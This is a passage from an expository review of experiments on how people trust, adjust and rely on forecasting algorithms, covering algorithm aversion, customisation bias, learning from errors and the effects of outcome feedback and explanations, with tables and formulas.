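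| Units produced | Cost predicted for 150 orders | Cost if customers order 100 | Cost if customers order 200 | Average actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $0 | $400 | $200 |
| 150 | $0 | $50 | $200 | $125 |
| 200 | $50 | $100 | $0 | $50 |

The tool predicts that producing 150 units will cost nothing, so the planner chooses that plan and is pleased with it. In fact, it will cost $125 on average, while producing 200 units would cost only $50. The tool's arithmetic is correct, but the planner has found the best plan for a level of demand that will never occur.

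The same method would have found the right plan if customers had placed firm orders in advance, or if the planner had tested each plan against both possible levels of demand. So what-if analysis is more likely to help when users know the important facts, or when they vary their assumptions as well as their decisions. This also suggests why reduced awareness could be harmful. A planner absorbed in comparing plans may not notice that demand has changed and that the comparison is out of date.

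Another condition is that users can search through enough of the possible plans. A planner who chooses between just three levels of output in each of 24 periods has about 282 billion possible plans. Trying a few dozen may be better than trying none, but a rule that calculates a good plan directly has a large advantage.

### Small adjustments to a forecast

In the planning experiments, users changed a model's inputs, but other tools let users change the forecast itself. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether being able to change the forecast made people more willing to use an algorithm.

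In the first study, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks, from 1 to 100, of 20 real high-school students on a mathematics test. They had nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers told them about a statistical model that was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. Two other groups had the same choice, but could make limited changes to the model's forecasts if they chose it. Another group saw all the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked.

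In the second study, people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. The third used the mathematics test again and varied how far people could adjust each forecast. The table shows how many people chose the model in each study.

| Study | Could not change the model | Could change the model within limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test scores | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (any 10 of the 20 forecasts) |
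| 2. Airline passengers | 47% | 75% (each forecast by up to 5 ranks); 77% (any 10 of the 20 forecasts) |
| 3. Test scores | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 percentiles); 71% (by up to 5); 68% (by up to 2) |

In the third study, participants could adjust the model's forecasts by at most 2 percentiles, so even perfect corrections could reduce the average error only from about 17.5 to 15.5. The bonus fell by 10 cents for every additional 5 percentiles of error, so these corrections could earn a participant at most 10 cents more. It is hard to see why an extra fifth of the participants would choose to use the model for so small a gain, even if they had information about students that it didn't use, unless they valued having some control for its own sake.

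People didn't use all the control they had. Those who could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles changed it by 5.0 on average, and those with a limit of 2 changed it by 1.3.

However, these choices don't show that control made people more confident in the model. In all three studies, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in the model and in themselves, and found no interesting differences between the groups. People may have thought the model was just as fallible as before but objected less to using it.

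The fourth study examined how 818 people responded to a forecasting method after using it. Everyone first made ten forecasts with an assigned method. Some had to accept the model's forecasts, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could adjust them freely. They rated their satisfaction with the method and their confidence in it, learned their average error, and rated the method again. They then chose a method for ten more forecasts.

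Before they knew their results, people who could adjust the model's forecasts were significantly more satisfied than people who could not. They were also slightly more confident, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. After learning their results, only the people who could not adjust the forecasts became significantly less satisfied and less confident, even though people with complete freedom to adjust them had made significantly larger errors than those who had to accept the model.

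Control therefore seems mainly to keep people from losing confidence after bad feedback. An illusion of control would have this effect, and the result resembles the 1991 experiment, in which people went on believing in their what-if tool after feedback showed that they had done worse with it. A more charitable interpretation, which Dietvorst and colleagues mention, is that people who had tried to improve the forecasts may have learned how difficult the task was and so judged the model's errors less harshly. Consistent with this, people who had been able to adjust the model ended up with more confidence in its forecasts than in their own, whereas the others had more confidence in their own. For the next ten forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it without any adjustments, compared with 12% of the others.

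### Does understanding work as well as control?

Participants in those studies knew almost nothing about how the model worked. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked whether people would need less control if they could see the model's reasoning. They had 280 people predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour, using the weather, the time of day and the type of day. The model's predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average.

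Some participants saw graphs of how each factor affected the model's prediction, while the others saw nothing of how it worked. The researchers independently varied how much control participants had. One group could either use the model's predictions unchanged or do without them. Another could choose the model and adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. The rest saw the predictions and could use them freely, so the researchers did not ask them to choose.

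Of the people who could adjust the predictions, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. The graphs made much less difference: 63.9% of the people who saw them chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not. But only 180 people made this choice, too few to determine whether the graphs had an effect. The results are compatible with anything from a decrease in use of about 10 percentage points to an increase of as much as 18.

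The groups also differed in how accurate their final predictions were. The table gives their average error in bicycles.

| | Saw the graphs | Did not see the graphs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not change the model | 121.6 | 137.0 | 128.3 |
| Could adjust by up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 | 109.5 |
| Could use the model freely | 96.6 | 102.7 | 100.0 |

Control significantly reduced the errors. People who saw the graphs made smaller errors at every level of control, but this difference was not significant. Bohlen and colleagues also found no evidence that the graphs changed how useful control was. They calculated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect such a small effect of the graphs on errors.

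The graphs were also a rather weak way of explaining the model. Participants saw them before learning that they would have to decide whether to use the model, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone had studied them. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that explanations might work better if users could change the inputs and see how the predictions change. But the experiments on interactive explanations of machine-learning models give little reason to expect that this alone would increase trust or improve decisions.

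These results fit what Dietvorst and colleagues found and extend it to a different task and a more complex model. The experiment mainly measured model choice and accuracy, so the results don't show how confident people felt. Participants also had good reason to want some say. Of the 280, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions, so at least some people could usefully combine the model's forecasts with their own knowledge.

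### Customisation bias

Solomon tested whether people are more likely to follow advice if they took part in producing it, even when their input doesn't change it. He calls this tendency customisation bias. In his first experiment, 168 people predicted the scores of 12 past baseball games whose teams they couldn't identify. They received statistics on both teams and a recommended prediction, supposedly from an algorithm.

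Of these, 49 people could customise the algorithm before each game by choosing up to five statistics for it to emphasise, such as home runs. Their choices had no effect, because Solomon had fixed the recommendations in advance so that eight gave the exact score and four named the wrong winner. The other 119 people couldn't choose the statistics. Each used the settings of an earlier participant with similar opinions about which statistics mattered, which guarded against people rejecting the advice simply because they disliked the settings.

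People who had customised the algorithm agreed with its choice of winner about 7 percentage points more often. They also rated their control over its accuracy 2.3 points higher on a seven-point scale, although they had no control over it. But they didn't expect its recommendations to be better before they saw them, and they didn't rate them as significantly more accurate afterwards.

People who customised the algorithm did not earn significantly more or fewer total points than the others. They rejected good advice slightly less often but accepted bad advice slightly more often. Agreeing more often could have been expected to help a little, because eight recommendations were good and only four were bad.

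Solomon also noticed that people in both groups were more likely to follow a recommendation if it seemed to fit the settings. If the settings emphasised pitching, for example, people were more inclined to believe that the team with better pitching would win. Any such fit was a coincidence, because the settings did nothing. This suggests that probing could mislead people. When an output changes as they expected, they may take this as a sign that it is correct, although it shows only that the algorithm is doing what they asked.

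The experiment had some weaknesses. Solomon ran the customising group first, so he did not assign people to the groups entirely at random, though he found no meaningful differences between the groups' backgrounds. Participants knew that the quality of the recommendations varied considerably, but they didn't see their scores until the end, so they couldn't learn from one game to the next whether the advice had been good.

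In a later experiment, the customisation was real. Solomon gave people a set of preferences, such as a fun activity with little cardiovascular exercise, and paid them to choose exercises that matched. One group chose without help. The other groups used a program that showed them five recommended exercises based on their own settings, five based on other people's settings, or both lists. After each of the ten rounds, participants saw how well they had done.

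People who had chosen their own settings were again more likely to follow the recommendations, even after Solomon allowed for how good the recommendations were. The result was especially clear among people who saw both lists. When they picked an exercise that appeared on only one list, it came from their own list 79% of the time. But none of the groups with recommendations chose better exercises than the group without help.

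Feeling in control may not fully explain this result. People knew which settings had produced their own list of exercises, but the program gave no reasons for the other list. Those who saw only their own list rated the program's reasoning as clearer than those who saw only the other list did. People may therefore have preferred advice they thought they understood, whether or not they felt in control. The baseball experiment is less open to this problem because both groups could see which statistics the algorithm was supposed to emphasise.

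### Can a false sense of control be useful?

Designers may not always need to prevent overconfidence. If people won't use an algorithm that is better than they are, even an unwarranted feeling of control may do more good than harm. Dietvorst and colleagues make this argument for letting people adjust a model's forecasts. Their participants often made the forecasts worse, but this may be acceptable if it stops people from ignoring the model altogether.

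The argument can be put as a formula. Let *q* be the share of people who use the algorithm, *a* its average error, *h* the average error of people who rely on themselves, and *d* the error that users add by adjusting it. The average error across everybody is then:

*q*(*a* + *d*) + (1 − *q*)*h*

In the fourth study, people who chose the unaltered model for the second set of forecasts had an average error of 18.2 percentiles, and people who relied on themselves had an average error of 24.5. If 47% of people use the model, as in the third study when nobody could change it, the average error across everyone is 21.5. If the chance to adjust the model raises this to 70%, the average error is 20.1 plus 0.7 times the average error that adjustments add for people who use the model. The adjustments would have to add about 2 percentiles to those people's average error to cancel out the benefit.

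In practice, the adjustments seem to have made very little difference to accuracy. People who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, which was not significantly different from the error of people who left it unchanged. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it combines two studies and because people who insisted on their own forecasts may have been worse forecasters to begin with. But the groups' actual errors support it. In the third study, every group that could adjust the model was significantly more accurate than the group that could not.

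This is a good argument for giving people limited control over an algorithm that is known to be better than they are. It fails if the algorithm is worse, because *a* is then larger than *h* and each additional user increases the average error. A company could make a poor algorithm more popular by adding a few sliders, without improving it. Solomon similarly concludes from his baseball experiment that making people more inclined to agree with advice is useful when the advice is reliable and dangerous when it is not.

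The argument also depends on how much people can change the model's forecasts. In the second study, people who could change any ten forecasts as much as they liked were far more willing to choose the model than those who could not change it, but they were no more accurate. When they used the model, they made larger changes than people with a limit of 5 ranks, which removed much of the advantage of using it.

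A strict limit also has a drawback, because users sometimes know something that the algorithm doesn't. Dietvorst and colleagues cite Fildes and colleagues (2009), who found that large adjustments by forecasters at supply-chain companies tended to improve the forecasts, while small ones were unnecessary. A limit of a few percentiles would have allowed only the small adjustments.

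## What does watching an algorithm's mistakes do to confidence?

Any algorithm that predicts uncertain events will sometimes be wrong, and people who use it long enough will see its mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) argued that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Their example is a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would shrug this off if the detour had been their own idea, but many would become reluctant to use a satnav that had suggested it. Later experiments in which people use an algorithm many times have produced more favourable results.

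### Betting on a model after seeing its record

In the first of Dietvorst and colleagues' five studies, 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer. They received eight facts about each of several real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each student had ranked on a mix of grades, reputation and later career. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

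The researchers varied what people saw before they chose between their own forecasts and a model's. One group forecast the results of 15 students and learned the right answer after each. Another group saw only the model's forecasts and the right answers. A third group made forecasts and also saw the model's, while a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then made a single choice of whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned a $1 bonus for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the right answer.

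Two other studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, asked participants to rank US states by their number of airline passengers. Another study, with 354 people, used the business student task again, but participants chose between the model's forecasts and an earlier participant's. The last column of the table compares people who had seen both sets of forecasts with people who had not seen the model's. The published test statistics are consistent with a range of drops in the share choosing the model, and the column gives the largest. The true drop should be close to this unless a large majority made the same choice.

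| Study | Alternative to the model | Model's average error | Human's average error | Drop in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Business students | Own forecasts | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | Up to 41 points |
| 3a. Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks | Up to 13 points |
| 3b. Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks | Up to 16 points |
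| 4. Business students | Another participant's forecasts | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | Up to 24 points |

The drop in confidence was significant in all four studies, but smaller in the airline task, where people made about twice as much error as the model. In the remaining study, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and they were reluctant to choose the model under three different bonus rules.

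Some people had a fair reason to prefer their own forecasts. In the first study, only 61 of the 90 people who saw both sets of practice forecasts saw the model do better overall, because luck can hide a modest advantage over just 15 forecasts. But even people who had seen the model do better were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. This difference was significant in every study except the smaller airline one.

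Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5.

| | Saw neither | Saw only the human's forecasts | Saw only the model's forecasts | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: confidence in the model | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| Study 1: confidence in themselves | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| Study 4: confidence in the model | 3.30 | 3.28 | 2.86 | 2.87 |
| Study 4: confidence in the other participant | 3.11 | 2.79 | 3.01 | 2.97 |

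In all four studies that varied what people saw, seeing the model's forecasts significantly reduced confidence in the model. Seeing their own forecasts never significantly reduced people's confidence in themselves, but they did lose some confidence in another participant after seeing that person's forecasts. So there is better evidence that people excuse their own mistakes than that they excuse human mistakes in general.

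### Was the loss of confidence a mistake?

Losing confidence in the model was partly reasonable, because people had expected too much of it. In the first study, people in the control group thought the model's forecasts would be within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, and their own 37% of the time. People who had seen both sets of forecasts estimated 37% for the model and 32% for themselves. Judging by the bonuses each method would have earned, the true figures were about 18% for the model and 14% for people.

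Experience therefore brought people's beliefs about the model closer to the truth. On average, they still expected it to do slightly better than they would, which should have been reason enough to bet on it. But across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. Someone who chooses the human when equally confident in both will abandon the model as soon as they stop expecting it to do better, even if it still does.

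In the larger airline study, experience made people's estimates of the model's error less accurate. The model's average error was about 4.3 ranks. The control group estimated it at 5.1, while people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own put it at 6.5. This second group estimated their own error almost exactly right. These results are stronger evidence that people judged the model unfairly than a fall in confidence alone, because people had seen the model's errors and remembered them as larger than they were.

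### Forty forecasts with the same aid

Participants in those experiments chose a method once and received no more feedback before their bonus was decided, whereas someone who uses an algorithm at work can reconsider every day. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) tested something closer to workplace use in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*. They asked 143 German students to predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds.

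The price depended on four known factors and a random influence. A forecasting computer used the four factors as well as anyone could, but because of the random influence it was right only 70% of the time. The researchers told participants this in advance and checked that they understood. In each round, participants could make their own forecast or delegate it to the computer, and they earned 50 cents if the forecast was right. They then saw how the price had moved, how much they had earned so far, and how much they would have earned by always delegating.

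Participants delegated 25.2% of forecasts to the computer in the first five rounds. The share rose to 42% in the next five and 46% in the five after that, but it hardly changed in the second half of the experiment and was 51.1% in the last five rounds. People came to use the computer more while watching it fail in about three rounds out of ten.

Participants still used the computer much too little. Always delegating to it would have earned them €14 on average, compared with €10 for guessing. They could also have matched the computer by working through the formula with a calculator, but only five did so consistently. Someone who delegates 51% of forecasts and guesses the rest will be right about 60% of the time, so by the end the typical participant had gained only half of the possible improvement over guessing.

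Participants already knew the computer's accuracy, so the feedback mainly gave them information about their own. Filiz and colleagues think that people began with too much faith in their intuition and gradually found out how poor it was. That is plausible, but everyone received the same feedback, and without a comparison group it is hard to rule out that some people got tired of making forecasts and let the computer do it.

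### How much can forty rounds reveal?

Users often don't know an algorithm's accuracy in advance and have to estimate it from what they see. If an algorithm is right with probability *p*, the standard error of its observed accuracy over *n* independent rounds is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* at 0.7 and *n* at 40, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so an aid that is right 70% of the time will usually score between about 56% and 84%.

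Suppose a user sees the aid get 28 of 40 forecasts right. A coin would do this well less than 1% of the time, so the user has good evidence that the aid beats chance. But an aid with a true accuracy of 60% would do this well about 13% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, a user would need to see about 180 forecasts to reliably tell 70% accuracy from 60%.

Users learn even less from the first few rounds. For about 16% of users, an aid that is 70% accurate would be wrong more often than right over the first five rounds, making a good aid look worse than useless.

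A small advantage can take a long time to notice. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), 88 people played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an unaided opponent, with advice from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. Always following the advice would have raised the chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2%. This 4.4-point difference is smaller than the standard error of a player's win rate over 50 rounds, which is nearly 7 points.

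Players did not use the advice more as the game went on. When it contradicted their first choice, they rejected it 49.0% of the time in the first half and 51.3% in the second. Those who saw the algorithm make more early mistakes tended to reject more advice later, and those who saw more early successes tended to reject less. The early success of their own first choices had no clear effect. Because players also responded to the algorithm's successes, the results don't fit a simple story in which every error drives people away.

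### Recovering from one bad forecast

Neither experiment compared an algorithm with a human adviser who made identical mistakes. Other researchers have made that comparison, with mixed results. Gill and colleagues cite two experiments, by Prahl and Van Swol (2017) and by Chacon and colleagues (2022), in which people reduced their use of advice more sharply after an algorithm's errors than after a human's.

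Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, studied what happens after people see an algorithm make a mistake. Participants managed flood defences and forecast a river's water level ten times. Each time, they made a forecast, saw an adviser's, and could revise their own before learning the true level. Half thought the adviser was an algorithm and half thought it was a human expert, but both groups received the same advice. The first piece of advice was very bad, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money, but the other nine were good.

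The researchers expected people to turn away from the algorithm more sharply after the first round, but found no significant difference. Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight people gave the algorithm's advice rose by 0.28 more than the weight they gave the expert's.

With only 87 participants in the final analysis, these results are imprecise. The estimates do not rule out a large effect, in which the bad forecast reduced the weight people gave the algorithm's advice by about 0.25 more than the weight they gave the expert's. The later difference in recovery was only marginally significant until the researchers controlled for people's initial expectations. Their measure also ignored the direction of a revision, so someone who moved away from the advice counted as having used it. The experiment is better evidence that people can return to an algorithm after one bad mistake than that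 they return to it faster than to a human.

The interface may also have helped by showing the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which let participants see that the first forecast was unusual. People relying only on memories of their own experience would have found that harder to recognise.

### One choice or many

Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* challenges the 2015 account. The study uses records of 221,000 decisions in which patients chose how much insulin to take and could use an algorithm's recommendation. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but this decrease was smaller than the increase in their use of it after they made a mistake themselves.

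These were real decisions with serious consequences, unlike a bet on a stranger's exam results. However, the patients chose when to use the algorithm, which could distort the comparison. For instance, a patient who already ignores it on most days has more room to increase its use than to reduce it.

A controlled laboratory experiment supports the finding and helps explain the contradiction. The asymmetry favoured humans when people made a one-shot choice, as Dietvorst and colleagues had found, but favoured the algorithm when they made repeated choices. Lin concludes that performance feedback is not a fundamental cause of algorithm aversion and may increase the use of algorithms when people interact with them repeatedly.

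One possible reason is that choosing once commits people to more than choosing each time. In the 2015 experiments with business students, choosing the model meant accepting all ten of its forecasts, including any that looked absurd. Somebody who decides each time can try the algorithm once and return to their own judgment if it does badly. This would fit Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people are far more willing to use an imperfect model if they can modify its forecasts.

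If the difference between one-shot and repeated choices holds up, the two findings apply to different situations. The 2015 experiments resemble the situation of a manager who watches a short trial of a new system and then decides whether to buy it. The experiments with repeated choices are a better guide to what a doctor or patient will do with a system they already have.

### Right most often or best on average

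People may learn the wrong thing from experience. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies in which the earnings of 1,351 participants in total depended on their choices. In the first study, the researchers collected advice from people experienced with the task. Those people were biased towards whichever option was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average.

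In the other four studies, new participants repeatedly chose between lotteries without being told the odds or prizes, and had to decide whom to trust when a human and an algorithm gave conflicting advice. The human advice came from the first study, while the algorithm was designed to recommend either the option with the best average payoff or the one that was better most of the time. Participants learned to prefer the adviser that leaned more towards the option that was usually better, whether it was a human or an algorithm. This often reversed their initial preference. The effect depended on how easily they could tell which adviser was right more often.

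Suppose one adviser recommends an option that always pays $5, and another recommends an option that pays $6 nine times out of ten but loses $14 the other time. The second adviser gives the better recommendation in 90% of rounds, but following it earns only $4 per round on average. About 35% of people who try the risky option ten times will see no losses, and those who do see one may dismiss it as bad luck.

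An algorithm designed to avoid rare disasters could lose users' trust in the same way. A stock-control program that orders extra parts to prevent an expensive shutdown will look wasteful in most months. Its users would see many small mistakes and might prefer a program that was nearly always a little cheaper but occasionally allowed a ruinous shutdown. Even if the feedback on both programs were accurate, users who count mistakes without considering their size would still choose the worse one.

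Participants in these studies who stopped following an algorithm might have been responding to how often it was wrong, and might have dropped a human adviser who was wrong as often. Their behavior therefore doesn't necessarily show a bias against algorithms.

### Earnings that fall short of an estimate

Outside the laboratory, users may not be able to tell a wrong prediction from bad luck. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 American drivers for companies such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended when to work and estimated how much they would earn. Each estimate was the average that other drivers in the same city had earned at that hour on that day of the week. Participants used the tool on seven days within two weeks and answered questions about it after each day.

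Drivers trusted the tool more on days when they felt they had earned at least as much as it estimated. In the researchers' statistical model, trust was 3.7 out of 5 on those days and 3.2 on the others, before allowing for changes over the week. Drivers were also about 21 percentage points more likely to maintain or increase their reliance on it after a day that met the estimate, even when their stated trust was the same.

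If earnings vary symmetrically, even an accurate estimate of the mean will be too high about half the time, so earning less than the estimate on a given day does not show that the estimate is wrong. The drivers felt they had earned roughly what the tool estimated on 49% of days, more on 23% and less on 28%, which suggests that the estimates were reasonably good overall. Much of the day-to-day change in trust was therefore probably a response to ordinary variation.

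The effect seems to have faded. In the fitted model, the difference in trust between good and bad days shrank by 0.12 points a day and would have disappeared by about the fifth day. When drivers looked back at the end of the trial, the daily outcomes had no significant effect on their overall trust. They may have learned to expect some bad days. But only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days, and those who lost patience with the tool were probably more likely to leave, so those who stayed may have been unusually forgiving.

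Some drivers saw a range of possible earnings as well as the average, which could make a bad day less surprising. Before using the tool, they trusted it more than drivers who saw only averages did (4.2 compared with 3.3), but the difference was not significant during the trial or at the end. One driver said in an interview that the low end of the range was so pessimistic that it had damaged his trust. With only about a dozen people in each group, the study was too small to settle whether ranges help users accept bad outcomes.

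### Does it help if the algorithm learns?

People may judge an algorithm's mistakes harshly because they expect it to keep making them. In four of their studies, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare a model with a human forecaster. They thought the model was better at weighing information consistently, but that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If those beliefs cause the harsh judgment, people should judge an algorithm less harshly after seeing it improve.

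In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested this with 452 people who estimated how many calls a call centre would receive. Participants made eight practice estimates before a ninth that affected their pay. Some saw an adviser's forecasts during practice, while others saw them only in the last round. The adviser was described as either an "industry expert" or "prediction software", and its practice forecasts either improved steadily or stayed about equally accurate.

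The improving adviser began with an error of 12.0%, while the steady one was never off by more than 6.3%. Both had an error of about 4.5% in the last practice round. The improving adviser was less accurate over all eight rounds, with an average error of 6.3% compared with 5.5%. The table shows the average weight people gave the advice when it counted.

| | Had not seen the adviser's record | Saw a steady record | Saw an improving record |
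|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |
| Software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |

People gave much less weight to software with a steady record than to software they knew nothing about. An improving record removed most of this penalty. The human expert gained nothing from improving, perhaps because people already assumed that a human could learn. But when both had steady records, the difference between the software and the human was only marginally significant, so this experiment gives weak support to the claim that people forgive humans more.

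It also doesn't follow that more weight was better. In a pretest, people's own estimates were off by 5.5% on average, exactly as much as the steady adviser's. If two forecasters' errors are unrelated and average out to zero, the best weight to give the advice is roughly:

*h*² ÷ (*h*² + *a*²)

Here *h* is the person's typical error and *a* is the adviser's. Using errors from all eight rounds, the formula gives a weight of 50% for the steady software and 43% for the improving software. Using only the last practice round, it gives about 60% for both. So people probably gave too much weight to software they had never seen in action, and too little to the steady software. The 63.6% they gave to the improving software was reasonable if they were right to expect its improvement to last, and too high if its recent success was luck.

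### Describing an algorithm as a learner

In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) told 200 people that either a psychologist or an algorithm had evaluated personality traits with 80% accuracy. People trusted the psychologist more (4.99 versus 4.62 on a seven-point scale) and thought the psychologist was much more capable of learning from mistakes (5.77 versus 4.48).

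In the next study, with 400 people, some participants saw only the 80% figure. Others saw that accuracy had been 60% for the first three months, 70% for the first six months and 80% for the first year. The fuller record raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00, matching trust in the psychologist, which stayed at about 4.97 whichever record participants saw.

Reich and colleagues attribute this to people realising that the algorithm can learn. The higher trust also has a simpler explanation. If the figures are cumulative and the number of evaluations was the same each month, an algorithm that was right 70% of the time over six months and 80% over the year must have been right 90% of the time in the second half. People who saw the fuller record therefore had reason to expect better advice than people who saw only the average. This can't explain why trust in the psychologist didn't rise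 as well, unless people had already assumed that the psychologist was improving.

*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 people made financial or healthcare decisions with money at stake. Participants used an algorithm more when the researchers described it as "learning", though this label provides much less information than a record of its performance. Above a certain level of accuracy, further improvements also increased use more for algorithms with the label than for those without it.

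The second result is encouraging because it suggests that the label can make people more responsive to good performance. But the label can also make people rely more on an algorithm that is less accurate than they are. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time alone, and a label persuades them to take an algorithm's answer in 60% of cases instead of 40%, without helping them choose which cases. If the algorithm is right 70% of the time, their accuracy will rise from 64% to 66%. If it is right only half the time, their accuracy will fall from 56% to 54%.

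A company could describe a program as "learning" even if it stopped learning the day it went on sale, and users would have to see many results before they noticed. A figure for the program's recent accuracy would be harder to misuse, because it would fall if the program got worse.

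## Is feedback on results enough for users to learn?

Feedback on results shows users whether an algorithm's advice was good, but not where their own reasoning went wrong. A sales manager who overrules a forecast and loses money may not know which considerations to weigh differently next time. Researchers have therefore compared feedback on results with explanations of the algorithm and with feedback on how users should correct their own judgment.

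### Results compared with explanations

*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared outcome feedback with explanations in two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the probability that each couple would want a second date. They saw both people's age and race, how the two had rated each other on six qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity, and how similar their interests were.

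Participants first judged 12 couples on their own, two of them for practice. They then went through the same couples again, saw an AI's estimate for each, and could revise their own. Some saw no explanation, some saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the model overall, and some saw a chart of the factors behind its estimate for that particular couple. About half of each group also learned, after each final estimate, whether the couple had gone on a second date.

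The table shows how much each kind of information changed the weight people gave to the AI's advice and the size of their final errors, compared with people who received neither feedback nor a chart. The figures are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals, in standard deviations.

| | Weight of advice, experiment 1 | Weight of advice, experiment 2 | Error, experiment 1 | Error, experiment 2 |
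|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | +0.30 | +0.27 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Chart for the model overall | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Chart for the particular couple | +0.13 | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.01 |

Outcome feedback significantly increased the weight of advice in both experiments. An increase of 0.3 standard deviations would move a typical response to about the 62nd percentile, so the effect is noticeable but not large. The charts had roughly half the effect, and only one of their four effects on the weight of advice was significant. Feedback worked about as well with a chart as without one.

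Ahn and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback increases trust more than explanations do. Their evidence that feedback increases trust is stronger than their evidence that it does so more than explanations, because the ranges of plausible effects overlap. In the first experiment, the range was 0.16 to 0.44 for feedback and 0.01 to 0.29 for a chart explaining the model overall. Everyone in both experiments also judged the same ten couples, so the results may depend on how well the AI happened to do on them.

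The weak effect of the charts is less surprising, since Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had already found that people don't follow a model more closely when they can see how it works. Confusion probably doesn't explain the weak effect, because participants in nearly every group rated the AI above 4 out of 5 on average for being easy to understand.

### More trust, but little more accuracy

The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so giving its estimates more weight should have improved theirs. In the first experiment, feedback reduced participants' errors, but this effect was only about half as large, in standard deviations, as the increase in the weight they gave the AI's advice. In the second, the reduction in errors was so small that it could easily have been due to chance.

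The individual revisions suggest why people gained so little. Among those who saw no chart, 57% of estimates became more accurate after the AI's advice, with or without feedback. But feedback made the changes in error larger. When estimates improved, the error fell by 43% with feedback and 31% without it. When they got worse, the error rose by 72% with feedback and 62% without it. People who received feedback seem to have revised more boldly without getting better at choosing when to revise.

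Some users went past the AI's estimate. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, describes a user who estimates 25%, sees that the AI estimates 50%, and changes the answer to 75%. This gives a weight of advice of 2, although the final answer is as far from the AI's estimate as the first one was.

Even the small gain in accuracy may partly reflect how the researchers measured error. They scored each couple as 1 if there was a second date and 0 if there was not, and took the distance between this score and the participant's estimate. People can reduce this kind of error by exaggerating. If a couple has a 70% chance of a second date, an estimate of 70% is off by 42 percentage points on average, while an estimate of 100% is off by 30.

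| Estimate | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The estimate of 70% is exactly right, but only squared error ranks it as the better one. Ahn and colleagues based participants' pay on squared error. Feedback made people rely on the AI more, but it didn't detectably reduce their squared errors across the two experiments. Ahn and colleagues also report that feedback led people to make more extreme predictions.

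### Showing the AI's profits next to the user's

A running total might teach users more than single results, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over time. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* with 609 people who played the manager of a bread shop. Each day, participants ordered loaves before knowing the demand. Demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for some participants and between 50 and 950 for others, and nobody knew the range in advance.

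In 30 of the rounds, most participants could use an AI. They chose an order, saw the AI's recommendation, and then either kept their own order or switched. One group received only the recommendation. Three others also received an explanation of why the AI worked as it did, how it calculated its orders, or both. Another group saw the AI's total profit so far next to their own. At the end, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7.

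| What participants received with the recommendation | Share of rounds in which they followed it | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why the AI works as it does | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates orders | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both explanations | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Running profits of AI and user | 48.2% | 4.84 |

People who saw the running profits reported significantly more trust than people who saw only the recommendation, but they didn't follow it significantly more often. The estimates are consistent with a change in how often they followed it of between a decrease of about 4 percentage points and an increase of about 10. The researchers recruited the running-profits group in September 2022, four months after the others, so they didn't assign people to it at random. They adjusted for people's earlier trust in AI, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

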